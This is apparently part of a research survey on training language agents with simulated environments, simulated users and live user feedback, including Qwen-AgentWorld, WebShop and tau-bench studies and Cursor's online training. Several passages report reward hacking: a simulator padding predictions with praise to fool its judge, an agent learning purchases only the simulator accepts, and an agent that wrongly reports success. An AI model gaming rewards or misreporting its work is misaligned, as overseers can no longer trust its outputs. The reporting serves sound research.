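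The training drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Some came from sandboxes, phones and desktops that the team ran itself, others from public sources such as terminal recordings, and the rest from the development of earlier Qwen models. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Data | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Recorded interactions, plus texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control | What tools return and how states change |
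| Supervised training | 7,094 examples with written reasoning | To reason about an action's effect before predicting the observation |
| Reinforcement learning | 92,308 recorded interactions, with one prediction from each | To make more accurate predictions |

In the first stage, many tool replies merely repeated the request. The team measured how many new words each reply contained, and used only 5% of the tokens in the most repetitive kind of reply for learning.

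In the third stage, a language model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The simulator learned to exploit this judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team then told the judge which content had to match exactly and added programs that checked some predictions for correctness. Reward hacking can therefore affect the simulator as well as the agent that later trains in it.

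The Qwen team tested the simulator on 2,170 observations recorded while leading models worked on established benchmarks. A judge compared each prediction with what the environment had returned. On a scale of 0 to 100, the larger version of the simulator averaged 58.7, compared with 54.7 for the same model without simulation training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The larger version scored 68.5 in software engineering but only 37.8 in search, which was still the best search score of any model. Simulating search requires knowledge of what is on the web, which can't be worked out from the history of the attempt.

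### Simulation with and without detailed instructions

The simulator's most direct use is to train agents. One experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that was not part of the simulator's training. The Qwen team generated 4,000 simulated environments with different files, accounts and requests from a small pool of real recordings. Training in them raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark, Claw-Eval, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another, QwenClawBench. The simulator's specialized training clearly helped here, since the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8 when a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, was the simulator.

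A second experiment shows how simulation can fail. It used two benchmarks of multi-step tool use, Tool Decathlon (32 applications) and MCPMark (127 tasks).

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Without control instructions, the score fell slightly on Tool Decathlon and rose by the equivalent of about four tasks on MCPMark. The agent gained little, and changes this small could be chance. The team attributes this to the simulator having too little information to give faithful answers. For example, if an agent opens a customer database that the prompt does not describe, the simulator has to make up the customers.

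The controlled prompts were based on recordings of strong agents solving tasks in real MCP environments. The prompts describe the tools, the hidden contents of databases, the permissions, and the final state that counts as success. They also include instructions for the simulator to cause specific difficulties, such as intermittent errors, results split over several pages, and batch operations that partly fail.

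The experiment doesn't separate the effect of better information from that of harder conditions. Giving the simulator all the facts but none of the deliberate difficulties would help separate them. The gain was uneven, with no change on the GitHub and browser automation parts of MCPMark.

### Fictional worlds and live search

For search, the team simulated 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent, invented facts. One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but imaginary phone models. A program takes an answer from the database, and a language model writes a question that leads to it. When the agent searches, the simulator writes results that fit the database.

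An agent trained on invented facts can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to learn false claims about the real world. A simulator of today's web would make up plausible facts wherever it lacked knowledge, and the agent might later treat them as true.

The agents trained in these worlds also improved at searching the real web. In WideSearch, an agent fills in large tables with information from the web. The item score (F1) combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the required entries that it found. The 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, and the 397-billion-parameter agent's rose from 70.1% to 74.0%.

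*Qwen-AgentWorld* also compares this method with training on a live search engine. Both runs started from the same 35-billion-parameter model, and the comparison covers the first 60 training steps:

| | Simulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch item score | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Searches per attempt | About 5, falling to 3.5 | About 5, falling to 3.5 |
| Pages extracted per attempt | 2.5, rising to 4.0 | 2.5, falling to 1.5 |

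The opposite trends in the last row come from the design of the simulated results. The simulator had instructions to hint at the answer in the search snippets (the short extracts under each link) without giving it in full, so the agent had to open the pages. Live snippets often contained enough information, so the agent trained on live search learned not to open them.

The 4.7-point difference therefore doesn't show that agents learn better from simulated search than from live search. The simulated run had less informative snippets, and it must also have had different questions, because no real search engine can answer questions about an invented world. A fairer test would shorten the live engine's snippets before the agent sees them. If the live-trained agent then learned to open more pages and matched the simulation-trained agent's score, the harder task would explain the difference.

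The result shows that a developer can use a simulator to teach an agent a particular habit, in this case opening more pages. This seems to have helped on WideSearch, where the agent must produce complete tables, but it would add cost and delay for a user who wants one quick fact.

### Prediction as training for the agent

A world model can also improve an agent without serving as its environment. The Qwen team took a 35-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised training and applied the simulator's reinforcement learning to it. The model practised predicting single observations and made no tool calls. The team then tested it as an agent, with no further training:

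| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch item score | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

Training in prediction raised the WideSearch score to 46.2, about as high as 60 steps of training with a live search engine did.

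The agent's reasoning suggests why. In one task, it had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server rejected the list's address. Before prediction training, the agent wrongly expected a new routing rule to be enough and kept changing the routing until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing rules, so it added the address to the list of known recipients. Across Terminal-Bench attempts, the share of such explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

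Part of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general, because the team didn't train a second copy on another subject for the same amount. The low starting point also matters, because the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, about what the experimental model reached. However, a separate project called ECHO supports the main idea. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, ECHO roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by training agents to predict terminal output during ordinary reinforcement learning.

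### Which simulator errors reach the learner

When a world model also decides whether an attempt succeeded, its mistakes produce wrong rewards. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied these mistakes in WebShop. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, using 16 groups of eight attempts per update. A public world model simulated the shop, and the researchers could also run the actual WebShop software to check the simulation. A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, including size and colour.

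They compared several ways of mixing the two sources. The last two columns give the success rate on 200 test tasks:

| Source of experience | Groups run in the actual software | After 120 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual software only | 2,400 | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Simulator only | 0 | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Random half of groups in each | 1,200 | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 updates in the actual software, then a random half in each | 1,440 | 52.5% | 68.5% |
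| 30 updates in the actual software, then a rising share | 1,440 | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The best mixtures finished with higher scores than training on the actual software alone, with 40% fewer executed groups. But scores fluctuated widely during training. The mixture that finished at 68.5% had been at 52.5% 30 updates earlier, and software-only training reached 66.0% after 90 updates. The evidence that pure simulation is weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one mixture is best.

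Mao and colleagues counted the simulator's errors by taking the actions from 9,216 simulated attempts and replaying them in the actual software. The simulator had given the wrong verdict on 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts, depending on the version of the agent. Most errors were purchases that the simulator accepted but the software did not.

As the agent trained in the simulator, false successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts after 30 updates to 131 after 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking.

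An error affects learning only if it changes the advantages within a group. With the simple advantage from the start of this report, two groups of four attempts could look like this:

| Simulator's verdicts | Correct verdicts | Simulated advantages | Correct advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |

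All four verdicts in the first group are wrong, but the update is the same as with correct verdicts. The second group has one wrong verdict, which changes every advantage, so the update reinforces the second attempt instead of penalizing it. In the replayed attempts, errors changed the advantages in 422 of the 434 groups that contained any. In the other 12, as in the first group, every verdict was wrong in the same direction.

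### Choosing what to execute

A developer may be able to run only a few groups in the actual software to check their verdicts. Mao and colleagues choose the groups whose advantages they expect a check to change most. The more obvious rule, checking the verdicts most likely to be wrong, could spend the whole budget on groups like the first one in the table above.

Their method has three steps. A small text classifier reads each simulated attempt and estimates the probability that it would succeed in the actual software. The method then uses these probabilities to draw 128 sets of hypothetical verdicts for the group's eight attempts. Finally, it calculates how far the advantages would move on average:

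$$q = \frac{1}{128 \times 8} \sum_{m,\,i} \left| A_{i,m} - A_{i,\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $A_{i,\text{sim}}$ is the advantage of attempt $i$ under the simulator's verdicts, and $A_{i,m}$ is its advantage under the $m$-th hypothetical set. The actual software replays the actions of the four groups out of 16 with the highest $q$ and corrects their rewards. The simulated pages stay in the record, so replaying the actions doesn't fix wrong observations. Correct rewards still make a large difference. In a separate experiment that continued training one checkpoint for 30 updates with simulated pages, success reached 60.0% when every group's rewards came from execution and 51.0% when they came from the simulator.

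The next table compares ways of choosing the four groups. All runs started from an agent with 75 updates in the simulator and continued to update 120:

| Groups to check | 200 test tasks | 500 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Widest spread of simulated rewards | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Most likely errors | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

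With equal training data, a neural network classifier was 17 percentage points more accurate than the simple word-based one, but the resulting agent scored lower on the development tasks, at 54.6% compared with 61.4% for the agent produced with the simple classifier.

The benefit was smaller when agents trained with these checks from the beginning. Over three runs, the method beat random checks by an average of 2.5 points on the test tasks and 3.0 on the development tasks. The researchers also reserved 500 other tasks for a single comparison, specified in advance, that used a learning rule that adjusts the unchecked rewards. The method scored 66.4% on these tasks and random checks scored 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −1.4 to +5.4 points).

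The classifier learned from 13,248 attempts replayed in the actual software. Replaying them took about three times as many actions as the checks in one full training run. A developer can reuse the classifier for later runs, though, and a version trained on only 1,024 attempts still beat random checks in the only run where it was tested.

The more common type of error also depends on the environment. In ALFWorld, false failures outnumbered false successes 97 to 45, so a rule that checked only claimed successes would miss most of the errors.

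### Real data and false regularities

Two general objections to simulators are that building them requires real data and that an agent may learn regularities that exist only in the simulator. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that both problems get worse when real feedback is slow. If a chemical synthesis takes an hour to check, a million checks in sequence would take 114 years. A simulator would be most useful in such a field, but the data to build it would also be hardest to get. They don't test a simulator to support this argument.

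The amount of real data used to build these simulators varies widely. In work reviewed by Li, Wang and colleagues, one group collected 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts for each of five text environments, and another collected 1.06 million from the web. With only 10,000 recorded steps, or roughly 1,000 attempts, DreamGym's simulator could train a WebShop agent to a success rate above 50%. Simia-RL's simulator needed no training on the environment, only an example in its prompt.

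These simulators depend on real data more than they seem to, because the underlying language models were trained on a lot of text about shops, calendars and offices. That knowledge would help much less in simulating a company's internal software or a new laboratory instrument. Uncontrolled simulation failed on Tool Decathlon, which suggests that general knowledge may not be enough even for common applications when the simulator lacks the details of a particular account or database.

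There is direct evidence that agents learn false regularities from simulators. In WebShop, the number of false successes grew, which shows that the agent was learning to make purchases only the simulator would accept. After 150 updates, an agent trained only in the simulator scored 7 points lower than one trained in the actual software. Snippets that always omit the answer are another false regularity, but this one was deliberate and happened to help.

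The best evidence for simulated training is that agents also improved on tests outside the simulator, namely Tool Decathlon, MCPMark and WideSearch. The useful things they learned must therefore have outweighed the simulator's errors. DreamGym's results also suggest that a short period of training in the real environment can correct for many of those errors.

Regular contact with the real environment may therefore matter more than a large initial dataset. Dyna corrected its model after every real step. DreamGym also adds new experience to the memory that guides its predictions, but that experience comes from the simulator, so it can't reveal the simulator's mistakes.

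## Simulated users compared with real people

A language world model can write what a terminal or a website would return. For many tasks, a model also has to write what the user would say. Li and colleagues treat a user's reply as another kind of text for a world model to predict.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a flight. The agent needs the customer's name and booking, and the customer may reconsider after hearing the price and decides whether the result is good enough. Recorded conversations can't replace the customer, because each reply depends on what the agent has just asked. Hiring people to reply would be slow and expensive. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *UserRL* that one of their training runs sends up to 4 million requests to simulated users.

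### How a language model plays the user

Most developers prompt a general-purpose model to play the user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which contains a goal, the conversation so far, and instructions to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. The model summarizes the assistant's latest answer, writes the user's thoughts, and then writes the user's message, which is the only part the assistant receives.

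Developers can also train a model to predict the user's messages in recorded conversations, rather than the assistant's replies as in chatbot training. Suh and colleagues did this with about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. They gave the model a short summary of what each person wanted, and also trained it to predict when the person would end the conversation.

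Two studies have tested separate questions about simulated users. One tested whether they behave like people, and the other whether training with them produces an agent that serves people better.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. The agent has tools, a database and a set of company policies, and a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, each person played the customer described in the task, then filled in a survey about the agent. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The simulators were run on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Four of them were models trained to imitate users or human conversation.

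The study's User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour, and each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of 47.6. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7.

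The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in band $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The score is $100(1-\text{ECE})$. The sixth score measures in the same way how far the simulator's survey ratings were from people's.

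The table gives the scores of three simulators. The "People" column compares groups of participants with one another, so it shows roughly the best score a simulator could get.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
| How much information, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
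| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, which was 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

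The index is rough. It identifies politeness and frustration by matching words, and it counts frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. It also compares averages, so a simulator could score well on many measures while playing nearly the same customer every time.

### An easier customer

In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing this customer opened with a short complaint and, when asked for identification, typed only a name and a postcode. The agent couldn't find the account and asked again, and the person replied with a username and the postcode. When the agent later asked which order they meant, they weren't sure. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request for identification in full sentences, giving the name and postcode and saying it didn't remember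 the order number. It then confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message and thanked the agent, all within three turns. The agent caused some of the difference, because its first search failed for the person but succeeded for GPT-4o with the same name and postcode.

Across all the tasks, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most lenient one. The 14.2-point difference is a direct estimate of a sim-to-real gap, at least for this agent and that simulator. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher rates to simulators that volunteer information, stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show real frustration.

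The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialized simulators than with real people. The researchers think this is because the simulators followed their role poorly, not because they were more realistic. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not make it more realistic overall. In a test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and get annoyed. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

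The participants, paid adults in the United States, were also acting from a written brief. Someone who has really lost a booking may be less patient or know more about the booking, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 14 points.

### Ratings and rewards

A simulated user can also supply the reward by rating the agent. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it rated the experience much higher than they did. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were 1.11 points higher on average on a three-point scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than the participants'.

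τ-bench's own reward doesn't use ratings. A program checks whether the database ends up in the expected state and returns 1 or 0. This reward had little connection with what the participants thought. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that got a 0. Of those that got a 1, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same for both groups.

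These disagreements don't mean the program was usually wrong. A customer can't see the database, so an agent that changes the wrong record and reports success may get a good rating. When company policy forbids a request, a correct refusal scores 1 but leaves the customer without what they wanted. The program can also be wrong, because some τ-bench tasks have known faults. Customer ratings and the database check measure different things, and an agent trained only on the database check gets no reward for being quick, clear or pleasant.

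### Does training with a simulator help people?

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was the plain prompted version. The second began each conversation with a real person's first message. The third did the same but also followed a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth was the model fine-tuned on WildChat.

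Training used GRPO with five attempts per group, and two language models scored each finished conversation. Every attempt in a group faced the same persona, so that none would get a negative advantage just because its user was less patient than the others.

The researchers then tested the assistants with 283 people. Each person worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post or a personal statement, for at least five turns, and chose between replies from two unnamed assistants at every turn. A second test used WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, and language models checked each reply against a list of requirements. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, counting ties as half a win. The last row shows a baseline trained without a simulator, which learned to write single replies to real, recorded conversations.

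| Simulator in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real first message | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted, with a real first message and varied personas | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| None | 67.9% | – |

Training with the prompted simulator raised the assistant's score in simulated conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original and won 57.3% of its comparisons with the one trained with the prompted simulator. Participants often described its writing as more personal and engaged.

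Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's WildBench result from 68.4% to 75.0%, but a larger model did not make the prompted simulator significantly more useful. A likely reason is that a larger model writes more fluently when prompted, while fine-tuning uses the extra capacity to predict people more accurately.

The baseline in the last row of the table, an assistant trained on recorded conversations, did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and the two tied in a direct comparison. This complicates the case for simulators, but WildBench favours the baseline because it asks for one reply to a recorded conversation, which is what the baseline practised. In longer conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than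 the baseline. People did not test the baseline, so nobody knows whether they would notice the difference.

These assistants were small and chatted without using tools. In creative writing, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points over the prompted one, but it made no clear difference in mathematics or coding. A simulated user may therefore matter little when an agent has a precise bug report, and more when the user is still working out what they want.

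### UserRL's tests with people

Qian and colleagues built eight environments that involve a user, trained models on five, and kept the other three for testing. In the travel environment, the agent earns 0.2 for a question that uncovers a preference and 1.0 for recommending the best option. In a guessing game called TelepathyGym, the agent asks yes-or-no questions until it can name what the user has in mind.

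An open 32-billion-parameter model simulated most of the users in training, and GPT-4o simulated them in the tests. A trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.57 across all eight environments, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o as the agent.

Five doctoral students in computer science then played the user in two games. In TelepathyGym, which the models had not trained on, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 32 of 41 puzzles with the students and 25 with GPT-4o as the user. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 32 with the students and 23 with GPT-4o. In a game about uncovering the hidden story behind a strange event, the smaller model scored 0.30 with the students, up from 0.18 with GPT-4o.

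In the interaction logs, the students sometimes added hints, such as roughly how long ago an event took place, while the simulated user could answer a question only with "yes", "no" or "maybe". This may be why people were easier to play with than the simulator here, the reverse of the τ-bench result. The trained models could use richer answers than any they had practised with. But the test doesn't show that the training helped, because the students did not play with untrained models, which might have benefited from the hints just as much.

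### When an unrealistic simulator can still be useful

As with the simulated shop's wrong verdicts, errors in a simulated user's ratings matter only if they change the advantages within a group. In this invented example, a user rates four attempts at the same task from 1 to 5:

| Who rates | Ratings | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 2, 3, 4, 3 | −1, 0, +1, 0 |
| A simulator that adds one point | 3, 4, 5, 4 | −1, 0, +1, 0 |
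| A simulator that adds two points, up to the limit of 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | −0.75, +0.25, +0.25, +0.25 |

If a simulator scores every attempt exactly one point higher than the person does, the agent learns the same thing from either set of scores. The third simulator's scores are so high that the best attempt gets the same score as two ordinary ones.

Realistic behaviour in a simulated user matters when it changes which of the agent's actions succeed. If a simulated customer always gives the order number in the first message, an agent that can ask for it does no better than one that can't, so training can't teach the agent to ask. Excessive politeness probably does less harm, because it rarely changes what the agent should do next. Training with a simulator that volunteers less information than real people do could even help the agent, though UserRL's test is too small to establish this.

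Measurements by Suh and colleagues partly support this view. Simulators generally produced better assistants when they were closer to people in the meaning and length of their messages and in when they ended the conversation. Matching people's capitalization or average word length was not clearly linked to better assistants.

A simulator's usefulness also depends on the task. UserLM-8B did poorly on the User-Sim Index, yet the most useful simulator in Suh and colleagues' study was trained in nearly the same way. Suh and colleagues expect that their simulator would also struggle with τ-bench, because it learned from open-ended chats rather than long instructions about an airline customer.

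### Simulators trained on people's reasons and reactions

A chat log records what people typed but not why. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) added conversations in which people reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. Their simulator, developed at Meta, writes a private thought before each message. They also trained it on 13 habits found in the data, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question.

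Phan and colleagues give 63.6% as their agent's success rate with real people. With every purpose-built simulator they tested, including their own, the rate was within 10.3 points of that. With leading general-purpose models as users, it was 82.4% to 84.4%, about 20 points too high. These gaps may be overstated, because Zhou and colleagues report the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2, while Phan and colleagues describe their agent as GPT-5.5. If Phan and colleagues reused the earlier figure, a stronger agent could account for part of the difference.

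When tested with nine other simulators, agents trained with MIMESIS also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. These tests involved no real people, but they still have some value because in Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that people preferred also did best with unfamiliar simulators.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that also rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before each message. People seldom say what they think of a reply. In the WildChat conversations used in the paper, users criticized the assistant in about 14% of turns and praised it in about 1%. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer a rating for every turn and trained the simulators on those ratings.

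On held-out conversations, the largest simulator's ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.45, compared with 0.42 for a prompted model of the same size. Its messages were statistically much closer to people's, but it was slightly worse at predicting when a person would complain. The practical gain is a reduction in computation. In Suh and colleagues' runs, the two judges occupied four of the eight GPUs, twice as many as the assistant being trained. Naous and colleagues report that using the simulator's own ratings as the reward worked as well as training with separate judges and used less than half the computation.

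As an assistant improves, it writes replies unlike any in the old conversations used to train the simulator, which then has to extrapolate how people would react. Suh and colleagues' simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, and the software had to generate another. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, so that fewer errors build up. They also propose retraining the simulator on conversations between people and the latest assistant, which would require some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

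## Learning from live systems and real users

An agent can learn directly from the people who use it. This avoids the errors of a simulated user, but it also changes the data. A sandbox can repeat the date bug from the same starting state, but a developer reports it to an assistant only once. The assistant changes the developer's own files, and the developer may approve the changes, correct them an hour later, or close the window without comment.

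The ordinary group comparison can't use such data. In a group of one, the group's average is the attempt's own reward, so the advantage is always zero:

$$A_1 = R_1 - \bar{R} = R_1 - R_1 = 0$$

The trainer can instead subtract the average reward over many users' tasks, as the REINFORCE++ method does. The update is still right on average, but a careless success on an easy request gets a higher advantage than a good attempt at a hard one that narrowly fails. It takes a lot of data for such differences to cancel out.

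### More attempts from one piece of feedback

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that even an accurate score for one attempt doesn't show the model what would have worked better. In their method, Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE), the model gets user feedback once and then makes more attempts.

SRE in effect turns a user's task into a sandbox task and uses the user's feedback to build a verifier for it. Before the assistant starts, the software saves the state of the workspace. After the assistant does the task, the user returns a score and a comment. When the hardware is free, the model tries the task seven more times in isolated copies of the saved workspace, without seeing the feedback. A frozen copy of the original model uses the task, the first attempt and the feedback to write a list of scoring criteria. It scores each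 new attempt against this list three times, and the median score becomes the reward. The seven attempts then form an ordinary group.

In one task, the assistant had to check whether code matched the design in a research paper. Without feedback, the model wrote criteria that favoured answers reporting a match, although a correct answer could report a mismatch. When given the user's comment on the first attempt, it wrote criteria that accepted either finding. The correlation between its ranking of the seven attempts and the correct ranking rose from −0.50 to 0.92. Over 100 tasks, the average correlation was 0.68 without feedback and 0.82 with it.

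The model tends to score its own attempts too generously. As with a simulated user's ratings, this does no harm if it overrates every attempt in a group by the same amount. Errors that differ between attempts do matter, but if they never exceed $\epsilon$ in either direction, each score and the group's mean shift by at most $\epsilon$, so no simple advantage is wrong by more than $2\epsilon$.

SRE leaves the user's own score out of the group because it doesn't contain the shared overestimate. Otherwise the first attempt would look worse than the attempts with inflated scores. The first attempt was clearly better than average in 54 of the 100 tasks. Including the user's score would have given it a negative advantage in 29 of those 54, so training would have discouraged good work.

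Tan and colleagues tested a small open model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, on a sequence of 1,800 research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets. They also tested two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. CASCADE shows the model successful past cases, and EvoSkill writes reusable instructions. The table gives the average gain over the original model during the sequence, and the final score out of 100 on 200 held-out tasks of each kind:

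| Method | Research: gain during use | Research: held-out | Office: gain during use | Office: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 21.3 | – | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

SRE did best in every column, though its held-out lead over CASCADE on office tasks was only 1.2 points. Much of its gain on research tasks came from the extra attempts. Without any user feedback, the same method reached 37.4, so the feedback accounts for about 4 of the 20 points gained. With three or five extra attempts instead of seven, SRE scored 33.9 and 36.5, slightly below REINFORCE++. Training with seven took 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 18 for REINFORCE++.

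The "user" in these experiments was a larger language model with a hidden list of requirements, and it normally gave feedback on every task. In a shorter test, the researchers made its comments misleading on 80% of tasks, and the trained model scored 29.0, slightly above the 28.2 it reached without feedback. However, the numerical scores stayed correct in that test, and an annoyed or careless person might get those wrong too. SRE also needs a workspace that the software can copy, so it could retry a spreadsheet analysis but not a negotiation by email.

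### Cursor Tab

Cursor trains on the reactions of real users, and it gets so many reactions that it doesn't need repeated attempts. It began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Each request involves one short action, and the programmer usually reacts at once.

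Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions. One solution is a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides suggestions below a threshold. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to help. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

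$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so training teaches Tab to show suggestions above that threshold and hold back the rest. The choice of rewards sets the threshold, and the model never has to output a probability. Showing nothing always earns 0, which gives the trainer a fixed point of comparison without a second attempt at the same request. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

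Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from dropping suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

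### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is harder to train this way because it may take many actions before the user reacts, and the reaction is harder to interpret. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes Composer's main training, which takes place in sandboxes that imitate Cursor sessions. Training on live use then refines a model that can already do the work.

Jackson and colleagues describe this live training as a repeating cycle. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users, and software in the editor records how they respond. The training system collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline.

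The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. User reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch, and outdated data would make training harder still. The short cycle is possible because users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects this to change as agents work alone for longer, with feedback becoming rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

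Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the outcomes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

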